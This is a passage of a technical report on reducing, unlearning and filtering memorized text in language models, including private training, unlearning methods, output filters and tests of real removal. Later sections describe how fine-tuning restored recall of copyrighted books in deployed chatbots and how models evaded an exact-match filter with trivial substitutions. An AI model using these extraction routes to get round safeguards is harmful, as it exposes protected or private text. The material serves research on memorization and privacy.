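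Fine-tuning an ordinary model privately takes less compute than pretraining one privately, and some developers may prefer it. But it protects only the fine-tuning data, so anything the model memorized in pretraining remains in the model.

### False statements in place of missing facts

In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a private model knows fewer rare facts but otherwise stays reliable. They used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model whose pretraining data ended in 2020, and fine-tuned it on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. These included 124 on AI topics, mostly new since 2020, and 231 science articles created after that date. They then gave the model each title and had it write the article. Software split the text into separate claims and checked each one against the real article.

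| Model | Correct claims, AI topics | Correct claims, science topics |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Private fine-tuning, ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Private fine-tuning, ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

On the AI topics, private fine-tuning at ε = 16 removed most of the gain from training on the articles. At ε = 8, the model was no better than one that had never seen them. The difference between ordinary and private fine-tuning was statistically significant in every comparison except AI topics at ε = 16. Both privacy guarantees are also loose compared with VaultGemma's, since even e⁸ is almost 3,000.

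The private models wrote false claims in place of what they had failed to learn, and often repeated the same ones. Ramesh and colleagues found that private training spread the models' predictions over more possible tokens, and they reproduced the effect in a simple program that counts which word follows which. Adding noise to the counts gave some probability to word pairs that never occurred in training, and most of those pairs produced false statements.

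The method described earlier for reducing hallucination is designed to move probability towards well-known facts, whereas the noise in private training moves it regardless of what is true.

Because the automatic score can be wrong, five computer science graduate students also checked claims from 30 of the AI topics, with two students rating each claim. Half the topics had high automatic scores under both ordinary training and private training at ε = 16, and half had low scores under both. On the high-scoring topics, the students' average truth rating fell from 0.51 with ordinary training to 0.43 with private training, and the share of claims that the source article supported fell from 0.54 to 0.32. On the low-scoring topics, truth hardly changed (0.18 to 0.17), but support fell from 0.19 to 0.09.

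The students agreed with each other much more than with the software on whether an article supported a claim, so the exact percentages in the table are somewhat uncertain. Their ratings confirm the direction of the effect, but 30 topics are too few to measure its size precisely.

Ramesh and colleagues also compared finished models. On the AI topics, 43.2% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 51.9% for Gemma 3 1B and 49.4% for Gemma 2 2B. Gemma 2 2B was trained on the same mixture of data as VaultGemma but is about twice its size. On science topics, VaultGemma did about as well as GPT-2 XL (39.5% against 39.1%), a 2019 model that could not have been trained on the articles.

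In a last experiment, they taught the much smaller GPT-2 invented facts and varied how often each appeared. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. At ε = 13 or lower, it learned none, even those that appeared 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all. Large-scale training can probably teach facts at a much lower ε, since VaultGemma's huge batches helped it learn some at ε = 2. The experiment also used only five facts at each frequency.

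The study is also limited because its models had to write a whole article and had not been trained to say "I don't know". A private model that learned to decline might leave out many of these false claims. Private fine-tuning did little damage to facts that GPT-J had learned in pretraining, so it may suit a hospital that wants to teach a model the format of its letters rather than new medical facts.

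### Neurons for memorized text

Another approach lets the model memorize but tries to control which neurons store the memorized text. *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) divides the neurons in certain layers into a shared group and a group of "sinks". Each document's identification number determines a fixed set of sinks, and only those sinks are active when the model trains on that document. After training, the developer deletes all the sinks.

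The method relies on shared neurons retaining common patterns better than one document's exact wording. Grammar recurs across many documents, so the shared neurons keep learning it. A document's exact wording appears only in that document, so training on others partly overwrites it in the shared neurons. The document's sinks are active less often, so they retain the wording better. When the model trains on the document again, the sinks already help it predict the text well, which leaves less error for the shared neurons to correct.

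Ghosal and colleagues first tried a simpler design, in which repeated documents changed only the reserved neurons and other documents changed only the rest. The model learned less in general and came to depend on the reserved neurons, so deleting them harmed its predictions on new text. The changing selection of sinks is meant to avoid this dependence.

In the main tests, models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters trained on web text and repeated children's stories. A normally trained model predicted the repeated stories far better than new ones, a sign of memorization. Deleting the sinks closed at least half of that gap. The models still predicted new stories about as well as models trained normally on the repeated data, and at least as well as models trained on deduplicated data. Ghosal and colleagues thus avoided the main drawback of deduplication, the loss of useful repetition.

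But up to half the gap remained, and nobody has tested whether determined users could extract the stories. The larger model also trained on only 2 billion tokens, about one per parameter, compared with more than 200 for Apertus 70B. The software must also recognize copies of a document so that it can give them all the same number. The method still worked when 10% of these numbers were inconsistent but largely failed at 50%. A novel posted in many altered forms could therefore be a problem for this method, as it is for deduplication.

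If the method works in larger models, it would be especially suitable for open-weight models, because the developer could delete the sinks before releasing the model. The developer could also train on licences and statutes without sinks, so that the shared neurons would learn their wording. Ghosal and colleagues suggest grouping documents by topic or source instead, which might let a developer remove one collection and keep another.

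Memory Dial, the system that Zhang and Emami used to study leaked test questions, is sometimes useful for the opposite purpose. It combines the ordinary loss with a "sharpened" one that pushes the model towards near-certainty about each training token:

loss = (1 − α) × ordinary loss + α × sharpened loss

In Zhang and Emami's experiments, training is normal at α = 0, and higher values add pressure to memorize. No setting suppresses memorization. Zhang and Emami suggest that stronger memorization could help with sacred texts, standard legal clauses and drug doses. Outputs also became more repetitive as α rose from 0 to 1, with the average similarity between answers to the same prompt increasing from 0.37 to 0.53. They call their largest model "OPT-27B", but Meta published no OPT model of that size, so the size of the model behind the top result is uncertain.

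A developer could in principle use Memory Dial to increase memorization of statutes and the goldfish loss to reduce memorization of novels in the same training run. This would require labeling the documents first, and the main experiments with Memory Dial applied one setting to all the training data.

### How the methods compare

| Method | What it reduces | Known cost | What determines which text it affects | Largest models tested |
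|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduplication | Memorization of text with many exact copies | Little; some loss of useful repetition | Number of copies | Common in large models |
| More data, or sensitive text early | Memorization of rare or early text | More computing for extra data | Frequency and training order | 8 billion parameters for more data; 1 billion for order |
| Goldfish loss | Recitation of long passages | No clear loss on general tests; rare facts hardly tested | A hash of the preceding tokens | 8 billion with a comparison model; 70 billion without |
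| Differential privacy | The effect of any single sequence | Large loss of factual recall; more false statements | Number of sequences that contain the text | 1 billion in pretraining; 6 billion in fine-tuning |
| Memorization sinks | At least half of the measured memorization of repeated text | Little loss in predicting new text | Identification numbers for documents | 1.7 billion |
| Memory Dial | Nothing, since it only adds memorization | Less varied answers | The setting chosen for training | 13 billion, or possibly 27 billion |

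On this evidence, deduplication and the goldfish loss are the best choices for a developer mainly worried about long copied passages, but neither protects an address that appears once. Differential privacy does, but the model learns far fewer facts. A developer would therefore do better to find and remove personal details first, and save differential privacy for collections in which most documents are sensitive, such as medical records.

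### Measuring the cost at full scale

The missing evidence is a comparison between large models that differ only in the suppression method. It should use planted text, as in the Hubble models, because nobody can count every near-copy of a real novel on the web. Researchers would invent and plant addresses that appear once each, chapters that appear in both exact and altered copies, statutes that the model ought to recite, and facts that appear between one and 1,000 times.

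They would then measure recitation and factual recall as in the experiment on wording proposed earlier. After giving every model the same training as an assistant, including training to decline, they would count right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately. They would also need to report recall separately for facts of each frequency, because an average dominated by common facts could hide a serious loss on rare ones.

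Training Apertus 70B took about 6.7 × 10²⁴ calculations, so repeating the run for each method would be very expensive. To test the goldfish loss and deduplication, researchers could instead take one of the intermediate versions the Apertus team published and continue training it in several ways. Training each resulting version on two trillion more tokens, the amount Swiss AI added to its larger model for version 1.5, would take about 13% of the original run's computation.

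Memorization sinks would need a new training run, because the model has to learn with them from the start. Differential privacy would also need one, because its guarantee covers only data the model learns from through clipped and noisy updates. For each method, researchers could first train a series of models from 1 billion to about 30 billion parameters to see whether larger models lose fewer rare facts.

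## Does removal or blocking after training hold?

Developers who clean the data or use the goldfish loss have to decide before training what the model should not memorize, and often they can't know. The woman hiding from her former partner may not discover that a chatbot gives out her address until thousands of people have used the chatbot. The Munich court ruled on nine songs long after OpenAI had trained the models that reproduced their lyrics. Retraining a large model from scratch would be an expensive way to remove one address or the lyrics of nine songs.

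Acting after training is far cheaper. The developer can respond to a particular complaint or court order and leave the model's other useful recall intact, including drug doses, statutes and sonnets. She can also remove a filter later, for example when a novel's copyright expires. But the text may still be in the weights.

### What unlearning is supposed to achieve

The surest way to remove a document is to train a new model without it. Unlearning tries to get the same result by adjusting the existing model. The formal definition resembles the one for differential privacy. For any possible result of training:

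P(result, retrained without the document) ≤ e^ε × P(result, after unlearning) + δ

The same limit applies with the two probabilities swapped. If ε and δ are close to zero, nobody can tell the adjusted model from one that never trained on the document.

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, call this goal "untraining" and point out that it doesn't always remove the knowledge from a model. A model retrained without one page about Kazakhstan would still know the country's capital from thousands of other pages. They would reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behavior, including examples that nobody listed for removal. The woman needs her address unlearned, because if a neighbor also posted it on a forum, perfect untraining of the running club's page would leave it in the model.

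Yoon, Jun and No (2026) object in *Position* that researchers also use "unlearning" for tasks such as teaching a model to refuse harmful requests. Many tests check only whether the model discloses the content, so a model that has merely learned to refuse can pass them.

The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse on the unwanted text. Developers usually combine it with ordinary training on other text to limit the damage:

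loss = −(ordinary loss on text to forget) + λ × (ordinary loss on text to keep)

The setting λ (lambda) controls how much weight training gives to the text the model should keep. The first term can fall without limit, so too much training of this kind can wreck the model. Negative preference optimization avoids this by limiting how strongly training pushes against the unwanted text. It treats that text as a rejected answer, much as Quote-Tuning treats answers with few quotations.

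Other methods try to locate the weights responsible for memorization. *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* (Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 ways of reducing memorization, 11 of them unlearning methods. Changes to the training objective were slow and ineffective, and fine-tuning worked but took a lot of computation. The paper's own method, BalancedSubnet, gave the best combination of removing memorized text and preserving performance. It searches for weights that are important for reciting chosen passages but hardly matter for other text, and sets them to zero. Unlike the loss-curvature edit described earlier, it requires a list of the passages.

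BalancedSubnet did less well in a later comparison, *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (Zhang, Shang and Li, 2026). It reduced the share of test sequences that Pythia-2.8B recited from 52.9% to 5.9%, but raised perplexity from 21.8 to 31.5. On the larger Pythia-6.9B, it reduced recitation only from 89.3% to 86.7%. Zhang and colleagues were proposing a rival method and may have tuned BalancedSubnet less carefully than its inventors would have.

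The Hubble models allow a stricter test, because each has a twin that never trained on the planted text. Wei and colleagues tried three unlearning methods, not including BalancedSubnet, on their 8-billion-parameter model. They aimed to remove half of the book passages or biographies that had appeared 256 times and preserve the other half. No method made the model match its twin on the removed half without damaging the half meant to be kept. A developer who removed one woman's details this way might also damage the model's recall of facts about other people.

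### Cheaper ways to stop recitation

The method that Zhang and colleagues propose leaves the weights alone and intervenes as the model writes. (A different Zhang led the work on Quote-Tuning.) It starts by comparing the model with a reference model that has had less exposure to the same passages:

signal = log P(token | model) − log P(token | reference)

In the paper's example, the training data contain "Alice's phone number is 555-0142". Both models predict "is" after "phone number", so the signal is close to zero. Only the model that memorized the sentence predicts those digits, so the signal there is high. Across twelve combinations of models and datasets, a tenth of the positions accounted for 30 to 89% of the total positive signal. Correcting every position would therefore do a lot of needless damage.

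From the high-signal positions, Zhang and colleagues calculate two directions in the model's internal state. One, the probe u, helps identify places where the model may be reciting. The other, the steer v, makes the memorized token less likely. As the model writes, software measures its state h along the probe and, if the result exceeds a threshold in either direction, makes this correction:

new h = h − β × (u · h) × v

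Here β sets the strength, and nothing changes below the threshold. This stage no longer requires the reference model, and the method takes 10 to 100 times less computation than optimization-based alternatives.

On Pythia-6.9B, the method reduced recitation from 89.3% to 7.0%, but perplexity rose from 19.5 to 29.2, meaning the model became much worse at predicting ordinary text. On a version of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on personal records, it cut recitation from 77% to 1% for records that appeared three times, but only from 100% to 84% for those that appeared eight times. It also made the model less useful, with one score falling from 0.61 to 0.22 in the test with three copies.

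In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) switched off attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Earlier research had found that models can lose many heads with little harm. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro gave every head an on-off switch, froze the weights, and trained the switches to turn off as many heads as possible without making the model worse at predicting WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They did not use any memorized passages to choose the heads.

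In GPT-2 XL, this switched off 729 of the 1,200 heads. The number of memorized sequences the model could recite fell from 5,590 to 315 when it had to produce 16 tokens, and perplexity on WikiText improved from 10.08 to 9.16. Switching off 729 heads at random reduced the count further, to 140, but raised perplexity to 147. A model that predicts text that badly will recite very little, so the choice of heads matters.

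A larger share of the longer passages remained. When the model had to produce 50 tokens, the count fell from 4,800 to 1,103, almost a quarter of the original number. The study measured the perplexity gain on a separate portion of the collection used to guide the pruning, so the gain may partly reflect specialization in Wikipedia's style. It did not test factual recall. GPT-2 XL dates from 2019 and has 1.5 billion parameters, and the Pythia models date from 2023, so neither method has yet been shown to work on a large current model.

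Both studies measured recitation mainly with greedy decoding, which can miss text that other decoding methods bring out. Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) used several decoding methods in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*. They chose 634 passages that OLMo-7B could reproduce closely, made at most five small changes to the model's weights for each one, and then generated 21 continuations per passage. For 24.45% of the passages, at least one continuation was still a close copy. REVS, the most similar earlier method, left close copies for 32.02% and needed about 75 times as many changes. Hakimi and colleagues claim only that their method suppresses a continuation, not that it removes the underlying information. That caution is sensible, since a program could easily generate thousands of continuations instead of 21.

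### When forgotten text comes back

Further training can reveal whether a model still holds text that it no longer recites. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) applied six unlearning methods to Yi-6B, using scientific abstracts and code. One method lowered accuracy on the forgotten text from 78.9% to between 66.2% and 71.0%, depending on its settings. One round of fine-tuning on that text brought accuracy back to about 77%.

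This was a worst case, because the fine-tuning data were the forgotten text itself, and even a model that had never seen that text would learn something from it. Fine-tuning on unrelated text also restored performance, but more slowly. Xu and colleagues tested what happens when deletion requests keep arriving, as they would at a real company. They found that repeated unlearning could make a model worse at everything, and in some cases further training could not repair the damage. In one case, unlearning appeared to remove only the chosen data, with lasting effect.

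A more informative test is to fine-tune an unlearned model on part of the forgotten data, check whether the rest returns, and do the same with a model that never trained on any of it. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) reports such a test, using a tenth of the forgotten data. The data remained hard to extract throughout from the model that had never seen it. It became much easier to extract again from some unlearned models, but one version of negative preference optimization, with a new way of updating the weights, kept extraction close to the level of the model that had never seen the data. This is one of the better signs that real removal may be possible, at least on a small benchmark.

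Forgotten text can also return after further training on data that do not contain it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers made a model unlearn a passage from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*. The model reproduced the passage after fine-tuning on general descriptions of the characters.

Yoon and colleagues investigated why this happens, using a model that had unlearned the names of invented authors. New training data brought the names back more reliably when it shared the unlearned material's sentence structure than when it shared its subject. They found that sentences with similar structure change the weights in similar directions, so later training can reverse the unlearning even if it concerns other people. Their remedy, paraphrasing the unwanted material in many forms before unlearning it, reduced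 recovery and did less harm to the model's other abilities.

A developer can accidentally restore knowledge that a model had unlearned. *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025) describes a model that had unlearned a set of news articles and seemed to have become worse at answering questions in general. Ordinary training on a large set of instructions and answers repaired this, but it also brought back the model's knowledge of the articles. Since the new data were unlikely to contain the articles, that knowledge had probably remained in the weights.

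Even compression can undo unlearning. People often quantize a model, which means storing each weight with less precision so that the model fits on a smaller computer. If unlearning changes a weight from 0.742 to 0.748, rounding to one decimal place makes both values 0.7 and erases the change. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) gives this kind of rounding as the reason quantization can restore suppressed text. *Bits and Memories* (2026) found that quantizing ordinary models eliminated some memorized text, but left most of it extractable at the model sizes people deploy.

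### How an output filter works

A developer who can't be sure of removing a passage can try to stop it from reaching users. An exact-match filter is the simplest way:

1. Software makes a list of the sequences to block, such as every run of ten tokens in a protected book.
2. As the model writes, or once it has finished, the software compares its text with the list.
3. If it finds a match, it discards the answer or makes the model choose a different token.

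In 2022, GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, offered users a filter of this kind, which blocked suggestions that matched public code for roughly 150 characters. GitHub had not published the details, so Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues built a stricter filter, MemFree, for *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022). Before the model adds a token, MemFree checks whether the token would complete a listed sequence and, if so, rules it out.

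The list has to be quick to search, so they stored it in a Bloom filter, a compact table that never misses a listed sequence but occasionally flags one that isn't listed. For the 800-gigabyte dataset The Pile, the table needed only 1.6 gigabytes because they listed only sequences that occurred more than once. Listing every ten-token sequence would have taken 40.5 gigabytes.

MemFree blocks every exact copy of a listed sequence, yet the models still leaked training data. When the filter ruled out the memorized token, a model often produced a trivial substitute, such as "&" for "and", a misspelling or a different punctuation mark, and then continued the passage. This could happen even when the user was not trying to get around the filter. Copilot's filter also missed memorized code written in a slightly different style. Ippolito and colleagues therefore said that this protection gives a false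 sense of privacy. In the prefix test, counting near-copies as well as exact copies raised the measured amount of memorized text by up to a factor of two, although they warn that their similarity measure misses some near-copies and wrongly counts some other text as near-copies.

### What a filter blocks by mistake

A filter that catches more near-copies will also block more legitimate text. The minimum match length involves the same tradeoff. Ippolito and colleagues note that a short minimum blocks common phrases and a long one lets copied text through. With a minimum of 150 characters, or about 25 words, a filter on novels might well stop a reviewer from quoting two sentences.

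Exact matching also doesn't distinguish copying that someone objects to from copying that no one does. MemFree's smaller list would contain the MIT licence and Shakespeare's sonnets, because the web has many copies of both, but not an address that appeared once. The filter would refuse the programmer and the student the exact wording they need and give the woman no protection. Real products make similar mistakes, as Gemini's filter did with the King James Bible.

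A developer can reduce these errors by exempting licences, statutes and out-of-copyright works, and by listing only material that someone has asked her to block. Such a list would suit the Munich order, which named nine songs. Blocking an address is harder, because people write the same address in many ways, and the developer would have to keep a list of the very details that people want her to forget.

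### Borrowing common words from a smaller model

TokenSwap does without a list. Prashant, Ponkshe and Salimi (2025), in *A Lightweight Method to Disrupt Memorized Sequences in LLMs*, start from the finding that very small models memorize little but still handle grammar fairly well. They run a small model beside the large one and let it set the probabilities of common grammatical words, such as "the" and "in":

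- For a grammatical word, new probability = α × probability from the small model.
- For any other token, new probability = probability from the large model.

The factor α keeps the total probability of the grammatical words the same as in the large model. To recite a passage, the combined system has to get every "the" and "in" right, and the small model has not memorized which comes next in that passage.

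Prashant and colleagues derive a limit on the chance that a memorized passage remains extractable:

chance ≤ e^(−γ × (1 − β) × length)

Here γ (gamma) is the share of grammatical words in typical text, and β measures how predictable the choice among them is. If γ is 0.3 and β is 0.6, the limit is about 0.25% for a 50-token passage and 30% for a 10-token passage. The calculation assumes that each grammatical word is a separate chance for the recitation to go wrong.

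In an extreme test, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model recited 83.4% of 2,000 stories exactly after training on them 50 times. TokenSwap reduced this to 0.1%. On Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which were not trained further, it reduced recitation by up to a factor of ten with little effect on tests of language and common sense. TokenSwap needs only the models' token probabilities, so someone could use it without access to the training data or the large model's weights.

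TokenSwap is better suited to novels than to private details. A phone number contains no grammatical words, and Prashant and colleagues leave numbers to the large model because changing them could harm its arithmetic. Computer code may need a different list of words. The method also spoils recitations that people want, because changing even one "the" misquotes a sonnet. But a developer could switch it off for such requests, which isn't possible with a change to the weights.

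### Books recovered from protected models

Commercial chatbots combine several safeguards, including refusal training, instructions to the model, and output filters. Judges in the American fair use cases gave some weight to these measures. Researchers have still recovered long passages of books from several deployed chatbots. The amount ranged from a small part of a book with one model to nearly all of a book with another.

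Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues found in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that fine-tuning could restore recall that models had seemed to lack. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 reproduced up to 85 to 90% of some copyrighted books, including unbroken stretches of more than 460 words. The fine-tuning data did not contain these books, so the wording must have come from earlier training.

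A control experiment supports this explanation. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the models on synthetic text instead, the models reproduced almost nothing from the books. Fine-tuning alone therefore isn't enough to restore recall, and something in the real text must have brought out what the models had already memorized. The three models, from different companies, also tended to recall the same parts of the same books, as we would expect if they had trained on many of the same copies.

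All the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't measure the safeguards on the newer models available in late 2026. They do show that a model's failure to recite a book in ordinary use is poor evidence that the book isn't in its weights.

### Hidden text and absent text

A passage is hidden if the weights still hold it but something stops the model from producing it, and absent if the model behaves as though it had never trained on it. Filters, refusals, TokenSwap and Zhang and colleagues' corrections can only hide text, because they leave the stored text in place or teach the model not to reveal it. Unlearning is meant to make text absent, but the experiments on further training show that it often only hides the text.

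A company that keeps its weights private may be able to tolerate memorized text that remains in them. It can combine several safeguards, watch for leaks and repair a filter as soon as someone finds a gap. It can also control fine-tuning, because outsiders can fine-tune closed models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro only through a service that the developer permits. The developer can check the customized models or withdraw the service. These controls may satisfy a publisher that cares only about what the model outputs, but they won't satisfy a court that treats the weights as a copy.

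The developer of an open-weight model can't control how other people run or modify it. Anyone can run it without the filter or the small second model. People also often fine-tune or quantize such models for ordinary reasons, and either step may bring hidden text back. The developer therefore needs to make sure that the woman's address or the novel's chapter is not in the weights before publishing them.

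Someone who asks for deletion also needs evidence that it happened. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) tested eleven unlearning methods against four requirements, and none met all four. The model should forget the requested data and keep its other abilities. The developer should be able to demonstrate a measurable change, but outsiders should not be able to tell from the model's answers that it had unlearned something. Otherwise, odd answers about a person could reveal that they had asked for deletion.

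Tiwary and colleagues' own solution improves the scores by having the original model draft each answer. Software rejects a draft if the unlearned model assigns it a much lower probability than the original does. The developer could then show the woman evidence of a well-designed filter, but not evidence that her address was removed, because the original weights, which may still contain it, remain in daily use.

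Only tests that give different results for hidden and absent text could provide evidence of removal. The table shows what to expect if a model has no filter.

| Test | If the text is hidden | If the text is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the text | It usually doesn't appear | It doesn't appear, except by good guessing |
| Compare its probability with that of similar unseen text | It may be higher | It is no higher than chance would explain |
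| Quantize the model | It may return | It doesn't return |
| Fine-tune on unrelated text | It may return | It doesn't return |
| Fine-tune on part of the text and test the rest | The rest may return quickly | The rest is no easier to extract than from a model that never saw it |

The best comparison for an unlearned model is one retrained without the text, but developers use unlearning to avoid retraining. Researchers can train both models at a modest size, as Wei and colleagues did, and see which methods pass every test. For a large model, a developer could plant invented passages and addresses in the training data, keep similar ones out, and later try to remove the planted ones. If she could still use the model to tell the two groups apart after fine-tuning and quantization, she would have no reason to trust the same method with a real removal request.

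She could also test the woman's address directly with the exposure score from the canary experiments, by ranking it against many invented addresses in the same format. An address the model had never seen would have an exposure of 10 or more only about once in 1,000 cases, so a score that high after unlearning would be strong evidence that the address was still in the model. A low score would be weaker evidence that it was gone, because someone may later find a better way to extract it.
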